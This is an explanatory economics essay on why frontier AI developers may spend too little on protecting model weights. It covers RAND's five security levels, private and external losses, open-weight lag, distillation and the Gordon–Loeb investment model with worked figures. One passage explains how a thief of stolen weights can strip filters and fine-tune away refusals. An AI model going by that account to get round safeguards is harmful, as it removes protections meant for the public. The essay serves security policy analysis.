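# Economic reasons frontier AI developers may underinvest in protecting model weights

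## What are model weights, and what would it mean to protect them too little?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine what it can do. A frontier developer (a company that builds models at or near the limit of current capability) usually keeps the weights of its best models secret and sells access to the models over the internet. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company. The developer then loses business, and other people may suffer too, for instance if a criminal group uses the copy to break into a hospital's computers. Yet the developer alone pays for the guards, secure machines and security staff that might have stopped the theft. Economists have long argued that people who pay the full cost of a precaution but get only part of the benefit buy too little of it. By this reasoning, AI companies may spend less on protecting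 weights than the rest of society would want, even when they manage their own affairs sensibly.

### What a thief gets

A language model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, explains that the weights determine what the model produces and that training sets their values using a large number of examples. Running the model also requires its architecture, the fixed plan for how the weights are used in the calculations.

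Training a model is the expensive step. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the research and development behind frontier weights in the billions. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) by RAND's estimate.

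Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. According to RAND, the thief still needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is hard to keep secret because an engineer can memorise it and the structure of the weights may reveal it. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in chip memory, adds that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible extra cost. The largest models tend to run in commercial data centres rather than on home computers, which, as NTIA notes, affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. A foreign state with its own data centres could ignore such requests.

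Stealing model weights also leaves the original in place. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, points out that a skilled intruder can copy the file without altering it, so the developer may never notice.

The developer also cannot monitor or control how people use a stolen copy of the model. Ordinary customers never have the weights. They send requests to computers the developer controls, so the developer can log or refuse a request, close an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once. A thief runs the copy on other machines, so the developer sees none of the requests and has no account to close. According to NTIA, developers who publish their weights on purpose lose control in the same way, and cannot withdraw access because people who have downloaded the file can pass it on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, expect similar risks from stolen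 weights.

A thief can also get around a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs that filter inputs and outputs. The thief can run the model without those filters. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but the thief can undo them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more, in this case on harmful examples. This takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the original training data can be ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

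A stolen copy gets no updates, and its value to a competitor falls as newer models appear. But an attacker can use it against a poorly defended hospital as effectively a year later as on the day of the theft, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection weights need depends partly on who wants them. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password theft to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system can probably keep out.

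| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
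| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the measures soon go beyond ordinary corporate security. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the developer keeps two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four layers, as well as hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. This limit can work because frontier weights fill terabytes, and moving one terabyte at ten megabytes a second takes more than a day. The experts disagreed about this measure, and some thought it both ineffective and harmful to normal use. SL5 requires eight layers, and any copy of the weights not in production use must be stored with no connection to the outside world.

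Model weights are a single large file, which a developer can at least isolate. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can leak in a brief conversation.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, the top level, was not yet achievable. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. Work on a specification for SL5 has started with *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which cites RAND's report and US government rules for facilities that hold classified material.

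The experts whom RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In economic terms, this is a disagreement about what extra spending on security buys, and so about whether it is worthwhile. RAND makes clear that a developer can't use the scale alone to decide which level to choose. That choice requires comparing the cost of security with the losses it prevents.

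### Private loss, external loss and socially optimal spending

Suppose a car owner is deciding how much to spend on protection against thieves, who tend to crash the cars they steal. In a theft, the owner loses a car worth $5,000, and other road users suffer, on average, $20,000 in damage and injuries. The $5,000 is the private loss, and the $20,000 is the external loss. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who makes it. The owner's decision about security has an externality because better security prevents some crashes that would harm other road users, who pay the owner nothing for this benefit.

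Now suppose that security comes in steps of $100, with each step helping less than the one before. The figures are invented.

| Total spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss the last $100 prevents, owner only | Expected loss the last $100 prevents, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | – | – |
| $100 | 6% | $200 | $1,000 |
| $200 | 5% | $50 | $250 |
| $300 | 4.8% | $10 | $50 |

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance. An owner who considers only the private loss buys the first step and stops, because the next $100 would save the owner just $50. Counting everyone's losses, that second step saves $250, but a third would cost more than it saves. Socially optimal spending is therefore $200, and at that level thieves still take one such car in twenty. Where a buyer can adjust spending dollar by dollar, the social optimum is the amount at which one more dollar prevents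 exactly one dollar of expected loss across everyone. The security gap is socially optimal spending minus what the owner chooses to spend, which here is $100.

Economists have measured a shortfall of this kind in drivers' purchases of Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars carry one, so a Lojack makes car theft riskier across the whole city but doesn't make thieves any less likely to choose its owner's car over another. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1997) estimated that owners got less than a tenth of the total benefit, and that in high-crime areas an additional Lojack had been worth as much as 15 times its cost to society.

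Security can also have negative externalities. Ayres and Levitt note that visible precautions such as deadbolts and barbed-wire fences may just send the criminal to somebody unprotected. A buyer of such precautions could well spend more on them than society would want, and the security gap would then be negative.

### When a developer spends too little

The test for weights is the same. A developer underinvests when one more dollar of security would prevent more than a dollar of expected loss to everyone, yet less than a dollar of expected loss to the developer. Write *P* for the private loss from a theft, *E* for the external loss, and *d* for the amount by which one more dollar lowers the chance of a theft. The developer underinvests when

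*d* × *P* < 1 < *d* × (*P* + *E*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. Spending another $1 million on security would then pay for itself for the developer only if it lowered the chance of theft by at least 0.05 percentage points. If everyone's losses are counted, a reduction of 0.01 points is enough to justify the spending. The developer therefore has a financial reason to reject any $1 million measure whose effect falls between those two thresholds, even though society would want it.

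If *E* is zero, the thresholds coincide and there is no gap. Even when *E* is large, there is no gap if no available measure falls between the thresholds, which could happen when a developer has already made all the cheap improvements and the next one means rebuilding a data centre. So harm to outsiders is necessary for this kind of underinvestment but doesn't prove it. A large *P* also gives the developer a private reason to spend more, and *P* may be very large because, according to *CloakLM*, the trained model is the entire product for many providers.

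A developer need not be careless to underinvest in protecting its weights. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US Council of Economic Advisers argued that firms rationally underinvest in computer security because they weigh their own costs and benefits but leave out the harm to customers, employees and business partners. One of its examples was the retailer Home Depot, where hackers stole the details of about 56 million payment cards in 2014. Home Depot lost roughly $300 million, and a credit union association estimated that the breach cost card issuers about $440 million in fraud refunds and replacement cards. Home Depot later settled with the affected credit unions, so the two sums may overlap, but a good part of the harm clearly fell outside the company.

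Gekker and colleagues apply the argument to AI companies. They write that each further layer of protection costs much more, while benefits such as lower national-security risk spread across society. They base this claim on reasoning and do not measure the shortfall. They disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. Bengio and colleagues similarly hold that developers bear only some of the potential cost of AI risks in general.

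A company's security level alone doesn't show whether it is underinvesting. A company at SL2 may be spending the right amount if its model could do little harm, or if SL3 would cost more than the losses it would prevent. RAND warns that the higher levels can require real sacrifices in productivity and convenience, which also count against them. A company with the tightest defences in its industry still underinvests if spending another $100 million would prevent $300 million of expected harm to other people but only $50 million of expected harm to itself.

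A developer can underinvest in security even if theft is unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $100 billion loss amounts to an expected loss of $100 million a year, so a measure that halved that chance for $10 million a year would be well worth buying. A developer could also be spending the right amount even if theft were almost certain, if the only remaining attackers were states that no affordable measure would stop. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked and could not be recalled. The lack of confirmed thefts could reflect good security, good luck, or thefts that nobody has noticed. The Council of Economic Advisers warned that breaches in which intruders steal intellectual property may go undetected for years. Even a perfect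 count of past thefts would not show how much loss the next dollar of security would prevent, or who would otherwise have borne that loss.

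## Who bears the loss when weights are stolen?

A theft of model weights hurts the developer and may hurt many other people, but it can also benefit some. A rival that sells the stolen model earns money from it, and customers may pay less. The developer may therefore spend too little on security, because others bear some of the harm, or too much, because some of the losses it prevents would have been income for someone else.

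### Losses and their bearers

| Loss | Who bears it | Does someone else gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, and the lead over competitors | The developer | Yes: rivals earn more and customers pay less |
| Reputation, if the theft becomes known | The developer | Partly: some customers move to other developers |
| Cyberattacks with the stolen model | Hospitals, companies, the public | Little: criminals keep any ransom, but nobody gains from a closed hospital |
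| Help with making a weapon | Possible victims anywhere | No gain that most people would count |
| A rival state's military or intelligence advantage | The developer's country and its allies | The rival state |
| Lower prices for similar models | Other AI companies | Yes: their customers |

Theft cuts the developer's sales and shortens its lead, which takes away the profit it expected to earn on its training spending. The money spent on training is gone whether or not anyone steals the model, so adding the training bill to the lost sales would count the same loss twice.

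A theft damages a developer's reputation only if people find out about it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a hack. The hack could then harm users and national security without directly hurting the company's finances or reputation.

Among the harms to outsiders, cyberattacks are the easiest to test for. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. The network's builders had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as a thief could. An attacker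 with a stolen copy might therefore be able to carry out similar attacks, but the tests did not measure the damage in dollars.

A rival state's gain from stolen weights is harder to test for. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) use "national security externalities" to mean costs of AI misuse that AI markets leave out. They also count a strategic lead over other countries among the national interests that companies' commercial decisions affect. A theft could reduce that lead, but few customers would pay a developer extra to preserve it.

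Other AI companies could lose money too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry fear that capable free models will turn AI into a cheap commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins. A stolen model sold at a low price would reduce the same margins. But most of what these companies lost would go to their customers, as with the victim's own lost sales.

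### Lost sales as a transfer

Suppose a rival steals a model that is very good at translating novels but useless for attacks, and sells the same translations for less. In this invented example, the developer loses $600 million in profit, the rival earns $250 million, and publishers save $300 million. Of the developer's loss, $550 million is a transfer, because the rival and the publishers gain that amount. The remaining $50 million is a loss to society, and might consist of the rival's expenses and the cost of running a second sales department.

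Suppose a security measure costs $10 million and lowers the chance of this theft by five percentage points. The developer buys it because it saves them an expected $30 million, but the expected saving to society is only $2.5 million, less than the measure costs. The developer therefore spends more on security than is best for society, and the security gap is negative.

To allow for such cases, write *G* for everything that people other than the developer gain from a theft. With *P* for the private loss and *E* for the external loss, as before, the loss to society is

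*P* + *E* − *G*.

The developer considers only *P*, so it has a reason to spend too little when *E* is larger than *G* and too much when *G* is larger than *E*. In the translation example, the two effects would cancel out if a theft did $550 million of harm to outsiders. A large private loss doesn't show whether the developer has a reason to spend too little or too much, because *P* appears in both the developer's sum and society's.

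The result depends on whose gains count. Some people would not count a thief's profit, though the publishers' savings would remain. A government may care only about its own citizens. If the thief and its customers are all abroad, the whole $600 million is a loss to the developer's country.

Economists have studied a similar problem in the law of trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company hides from its competitors, such as a customer list or a manufacturing process. In *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991) reason that the cost of keeping a secret should be roughly proportional to its value to potential thieves. If most of that value is profit that would move from the company to the thief, the company can spend heavily to prevent a theft that would cost society little. Thieves also waste resources, because they spend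 money to get information that already exists.

Lemley (2008) argues in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* that without legal protection, companies in some industries would invest too much in secrecy. Trade secret law gives them a substitute for physical barriers and restrictive contracts. In one American case, a competitor hired a pilot to photograph a chemical plant that DuPont was building. Flying there broke no law, but the court held that taking the pictures violated DuPont's trade secrets. Without such a rule, DuPont might have had to hide the site from the air. To sue, an owner must have taken reasonable precautions, but Lemley notes that these need not be completely effective.

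The law is a weaker substitute for security when the thief is a foreign state. A court can order a domestic competitor to pay damages, but a foreign intelligence service can ignore such an order. By Lemley's reasoning, a developer that mainly fears foreign thieves has to rely on its own security measures. If its model is harmless, it may well buy more of them than society would want.

Secrecy can also hold back other people's work. Friedman and colleagues observe that every producer of information also consumes it, since new information is made largely from old information. This problem applies more to research know-how, which rivals can build on, than to weights, which mainly let their holder run one particular model.

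A strong counterargument is that if thieves could copy every new model, fewer companies would spend billions on training one, and customers would go without the models that were never made. That loss falls on outsiders, so it belongs in *E* even for a model that can't hurt anyone. Lemley describes encouraging new inventions as a main purpose of trade secret protection. A single theft of a harmless model probably does little to discourage training across the industry, but regular thefts might do a lot. Whether a developer of harmless models overspends therefore depends on how common theft is and how the profits from theft are shared.

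### When harm to others outweighs the transfer

Frontier models can do more harm than the translation model in the example. Suppose the stolen model could also help criminals shut down hospitals and power companies, and that the expected damage from a theft is $5 billion. The measure that lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points is now worth about $250 million to society, but it is still worth only $30 million to the developer, which would turn it down if it cost more than that.

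How the loss divides between the developer and everyone else also depends on the thief. A commercial competitor takes the developer's customers, so the developer's loss is large, but much of it is a transfer to the competitor. A criminal group that uses the model to break into companies doesn't compete for subscriptions, so the developer loses few sales. An intelligence service that runs its copy quietly may cause no loss that shows up in the developer's accounts, unless it passes the weights on to companies in its own country. The thieves who do the most damage to outsiders may therefore reduce the developer's revenue the least, and a developer that plans its security around lost sales would then be poorly prepared for them.

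All this assumes that the stolen copy makes a real difference to what the thief can do. An attacker who fails to steal a frontier model can still, for example, use a weaker model or train a new one. The external loss from a theft is therefore only the extra harm that the stolen copy makes possible, which could be small for several reasons.

### A lead of only a few months

A would-be thief can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. If open-weight models could do everything that secret ones can, stealing weights would add no harm.

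Open-weight models are close behind proprietary ones in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) placed models on a common index of benchmark scores and measured each open model's lag as the number of days since a proprietary model on public sale first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The best open model's lag grows by a day each day until a better one is released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates from September, both of about four months.

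Open-weight models have trailed further in cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The latest estimate, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), is that the July gap has broadly held. On three new cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

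Models separated by a short lag can still differ greatly in ability. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's general index. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking skills for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

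By these figures, the external loss is limited but not zero. Suppose that attackers with a frontier model could do $200 million more damage each month than attackers with the best free one. If free models take five months to catch up, a theft on the day of release adds $1 billion of harm. Attacks may well continue after that, but they no longer depend on the theft, because attackers could use a free model instead. This also applies to the attacks on poorly defended hospitals that a stolen model could support a year later.

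Defenders can use those months to fix flaws and prepare. AISI describes the gap as advance notice of when frontier abilities will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply. A theft removes that notice, possibly without anyone realizing it.

Raschka's measure of the lag also understates a thief's lead, because it starts on the day a proprietary model goes on sale. Developers train and test a model before they sell it, so the best model in a company's data centre may be well ahead of the best one customers can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In the example above, a thief who took the weights three months before release would be eight months ahead of the free models, and the added harm would rise to $1.6 billion. The harm per month could also be higher if the developer held the model back because it was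 dangerous.

Free competing models also reduce the developer's private loss from theft. When customers can get a nearly equal model for little money, the developer already has to limit its prices, so it has less profit to lose. If the private loss shrinks by the same proportion as the external loss, each dollar spent on security becomes less valuable to everyone, but the developer's share of the benefit stays the same.

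### How quickly a stolen copy ages

Progress in AI makes any given set of weights less valuable. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that better algorithms and chips cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train today, a thief would save $100 million by stealing it now, $25 million by stealing it in a year, and about $6 million by stealing it in two years.

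This is a good argument against spending heavily to protect old models, but it is much less persuasive for new ones, because a thief can gain lasting benefits from a copy while it is still current. An intelligence service can use it to break into networks, and the documents it takes don't lose their value when a better model appears. A rival developer can use the stolen model's answers to train its own next model. An intruder who stays undetected in the developer's systems can also steal the model's successor, so the thief's copy never falls behind.

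Model ageing may even widen the gap between private and external loss. A developer earns money from a model over months of sales, some of which it would soon have lost to newer models anyway, whereas an attacker can do a lot of damage in the first few weeks, before defenders adapt.

### The cost of running a stolen model

A thief who skips the cost of training still has to pay for the computers that run the model. RAND's 2024 estimate of this cost was tiny, but newer models may reason at length before answering, which takes far more computing. Ord examines what would happen if developers stopped making models much larger than GPT-4 and improved them by spending a hundred times more computing on each answer. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, and running it on anything like the scale of today's leading models would cost far more than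 that. This would make the weights less worth stealing and guarding.

Ord's argument applies best to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers. It is hard to reconcile with *CloakLM*'s assumption that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible extra cost. But an attacker may need only a few successful runs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for six versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. The model worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users, without human help, and each exploit cost about $1,000.

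GLM-5.3 is free to download, so nobody has to steal weights to repeat that test. But the test does show that computing costs won't stop a criminal group from doing large-scale harm. High running costs would hurt a commercial thief much more, so they would protect the developer's sales better than they protect the public.

A state could afford to run a stolen model more widely, but only as far as its computing capacity allowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A Chinese agency could not use a stolen model as widely as American companies use theirs across a whole economy, but it would hardly need to if it wanted the model for a few hundred intelligence targets.

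Ord also considers a case in which developers spend the extra computing during training rather than on each answer. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. It played against itself and searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, which made it stronger but slow. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search directly, and repeated the process with the improved network. Each round moved some of the benefit of the search into the weights. A thief who copied weights trained this way would get the results of all that computing without paying for it, so stealing them would be more worthwhile than before. Ord treats both cases as possibilities and expects developers to do some of each.

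### Distillation as a cheaper route

A company can also copy many of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation, and it requires only access to the other model, which the company can buy or get through a middleman.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning about this practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have collected billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. The agencies call distillation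 the core of the companies' AI strategy and conclude that it has given them much shorter development times and lower training costs. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

If a rival can get most of a model's abilities by training on its answers, stronger protection for the weights may bring little benefit. This is a serious objection to spending heavily on protection against commercial rivals, because it only denies them what they could do with the real model but not with an imitation.

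That difference can be large. Brundage argues that people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation, and expects that attackers will sometimes still want the actual weights. He notes that DeepSeek's R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if DeepSeek had trained it partly on OpenAI's answers. Kimi K3's low score in the July hacking tests fits this view, because the agencies found that Moonshot had trained it on data from a frontier model. One possible reason for the low score is that American developers block many dangerous requests, so distillers can collect few answers to them. But the shortfall may be temporary, since Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with a June frontier model within months.

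Developers also have defences against distillation that don't work against theft. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers watch for unusual accounts, slightly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. These measures all rely on the distiller sending requests to the developer's computers, which someone with a stolen copy doesn't do.

For the same reason, distillers can't copy a model that the developer hasn't yet released to anyone outside. Open-weight models are also furthest behind these unreleased models, so the usual substitutes for theft are least effective here. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that models which companies keep for their own use can create misuse risks that governments find hard to manage. The developer has a lead and future sales to protect, but a thief who wants an unreleased model for espionage or cyberattacks may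 do little damage to either.

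## How much would a self-interested developer spend on security?

A developer that cares only about its own losses still has good reason to protect its weights. The Gordon–Loeb model is the usual way to calculate how much it would spend. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modeled how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Farrow, in *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm*, counts algorithms and intellectual property as such information, so the model can cover weights too. The original model leaves out harm to anyone but the company.

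### The parts of the model

The table lists the model's symbols, with invented figures for a frontier developer. Gordon and Loeb's λ, the company's loss from a breach, is the private loss *P* from earlier sections.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | Chance that someone tries to steal the weights | 100% |
| *P* | The developer's loss if a theft succeeds | $10 billion |
| *L* | Potential loss, *t* × *P* | $10 billion |
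| *v* | Vulnerability: chance that an attempt succeeds if the developer spends nothing more | 20% |
| *z* | Extra spending on security | The developer chooses |
| *S*(*z*, *v*) | Breach probability function: chance that an attempt succeeds after the developer spends *z* | Depends on *z* |

Farrow treats a fall in the share price as a result of lower expected profits, so the developer shouldn't add it to the lost profits in *P*.

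The spending *z* adds to the developer's existing security. Without this extra spending, the expected loss is *vL*, or $2 billion in the example.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about *S*:

- Information that nobody can steal stays safe however little the company spends: *S*(*z*, 0) = 0.
- A company that spends nothing more keeps its present vulnerability: *S*(0, *v*) = *v*.
- Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. Enough spending can bring the chance as close to zero as the company likes, but never all the way.

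They illustrate perfect security with a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, where even legitimate users couldn't get at the information. A developer can't isolate the weights of a model it sells that completely, because it has to run the model for customers.

Gordon and Loeb also hold *t* fixed, so the company can make theft harder but can't change whether anyone tries. Real attackers may respond to better defences. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) finds that this response generally raises the best level of spending.

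### Where spending stops

The benefit of spending *z* is the fall in expected loss. Subtracting the cost gives the net benefit:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

The net benefit grows as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Each dollar prevents less than the one before, so there is a single best place to stop, where the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

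−(∂*S*/∂*z*) × *L* = 1.

Here ∂*S*/∂*z* is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar, which is negative because spending makes a breach less likely. If even the first extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the developer should spend nothing more.

To get an actual sum, the developer needs a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb study two families of formulas. They call the simpler one Class I:

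*S* = *v* / (*az* + 1)^*b*.

The higher *a* and *b* are, the more a given amount of security spending reduces the chance of theft. Suppose that *b* is 1, *a* is 4 per billion dollars, and the chance of theft with no spending is 20%. The first $250 million then halves that chance to 10%, and halving it again to 5% takes another $500 million.

With *b* = 1, the next dollar prevents *avL* / (*az* + 1)² dollars of expected loss. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *z* gives

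*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*.

In the example, *avL* is 4 × 0.2 × 10 = 8, so the best extra spending is (√8 − 1) / 4, or about $0.46 billion.

| Extra spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss | Loss the next dollar prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion | $8.00 |
| $100 million | 14.3% | $1.43 billion | $1.53 billion | $4.08 |
| $250 million | 10% | $1.00 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.00 |
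| $457 million | 7.1% | $0.71 billion | $1.16 billion | $1.00 |
| $750 million | 5% | $0.50 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.50 |
| $1 billion | 4% | $0.40 billion | $1.40 billion | $0.32 |

The developer stops spending at $457 million and accepts a 7.1% chance of theft. Raising spending to $1 billion would cost another $543 million and prevent only $307 million of expected loss.

Small mistakes in how much to spend cost the developer little. If it spent $250 million instead of $457 million, it would be only about $86 million worse off on average, although thieves would be about 40% more likely to succeed. It would do equally well by spending $250 million or $750 million, even though the smaller sum leaves twice the chance of theft. The choice between those two sums matters much more to anyone else a theft would hurt.

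When more is at stake, the developer spends more, but not in proportion. Doubling the potential loss to $20 billion raises its optimal spending from $457 million to $750 million, an increase of 64%. With a potential loss of $1.25 billion or less, the developer would spend nothing extra.

Better security tools can raise or lower spending. If *a* were 20 instead of 4, the developer would spend just $266 million and cut the chance of theft to 3.2%. If *a* were 0.5, security would work so badly that the developer would spend nothing. An outsider who sees only a small security budget therefore can't tell whether protection is very effective or nearly useless.

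### Why the most vulnerable weights may not deserve the most money

With a Class I formula, a more vulnerable asset never deserves less money. Gordon and Loeb's other family, Class II, gives a different answer:

*S* = *v*^(*az* + 1).

Here spending raises the vulnerability to a higher power. This helps a lot when *v* is small, since 0.2 squared is 0.04, but very little when *v* is close to 1, since 0.99 squared is still 0.98. The best spending is

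*z* = ln(−*avL* ln *v*) / (−*a* ln *v*),

or zero if this comes out negative. The next table compares the two families for a potential loss of $10 billion, again with invented values of *a*.

| Vulnerability | Best spending, Class I (*a* = 4, *b* = 1) | Best spending, Class II (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.10 billion | $0.13 billion |
| 20% | $0.46 billion | $0.73 billion |
| 50% | $0.87 billion | $1.79 billion |
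| 80% | $1.16 billion | $2.60 billion |
| 90% | $1.25 billion | $0 |

At 90% vulnerability under Class II, the first dollar would prevent only about 95 cents of expected loss, and later dollars would prevent even less. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that spending is sure to rise with vulnerability if an extra dollar always prevents at least as much expected loss for a more vulnerable asset. Class I meets this condition, but Class II doesn't.

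Gordon and Loeb describe a company trying to sell one of its business units. So many people know about the sale that watching them all would be expensive and would barely help to keep the secret. A developer might see defending against the most capable states the same way. If it believes that a state's top-priority operation would succeed nine times in ten regardless of its defenses, it may reasonably spend its money on stopping criminals and disgruntled employees. This choice would make financial sense for the developer even if theft by the state would do the most harm to other people.

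An asset can also need less money because its weaknesses are cheap to fix. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou give an example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model. A hypothetical appliance maker estimates the value and vulnerability of each of its databases, then adds $1 million at a time to a database's protection as long as each addition prevents at least $1 million of expected loss. In the example, spending reduces the chance of a breach more when that chance starts higher. A $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million. Another of the same value with an 80% chance gets only $3 million, because that is enough to cut its chance of a breach to about 1%. A developer could set security budgets for its unreleased, current and retired models in the same way.

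### The 37% ceiling

In the example with 20% vulnerability, the developer's best spending under Class I was 23% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both families the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For Class I, the highest possible share is

(*b* / (*b* + 1))^(*b* + 1).

That comes to 25% when *b* = 1 and 30% when *b* = 2, and it approaches 37% as *b* grows. For Class II, the share is ln(*y*)/*y*, where *y* = −*avL* ln *v*, and it peaks at 1/e when *y* = e.

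The 37% applies to the expected loss, which is usually much smaller than the potential loss. In the example, the ceiling is about $740 million, whereas 37% of the potential loss would be $3.7 billion. The 37% is also a maximum, so a developer that spends 10% of its expected loss isn't necessarily spending too little.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every formula that meets their assumptions. Ebel and Mitra report that two mathematicians, Baryshnikov and Lelarge, independently proved that it does for formulas that are log-convex in spending, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining chance of theft than the dollar before. Gordon and Loeb make the weaker assumption that each dollar removes fewer percentage points than the dollar before. For example, if one sum of money cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 10% and a second equal sum cuts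 it to 4%, the reduction shrinks from ten points to six, as Gordon and Loeb require. But the second sum removes 60% of the remaining chance and the first only 50%, so the formula isn't log-convex.

Lelarge's proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains when the developer has spent the best amount, *z*. The last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, which is a fraction 1/*R* of what remains. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction. Working backwards through all *z* dollars, the expected loss must have started at

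*vL* ≥ *R* × e^(*z*/*R*)

or more. Spending as a share of the original expected loss is therefore at most (*z*/*R*) × e^(−*z*/*R*). For any number *u*, the product *u* × e^(−*u*) is never more than 1/e, which it reaches when *u* is 1. The share therefore can't be more than 1/e either.

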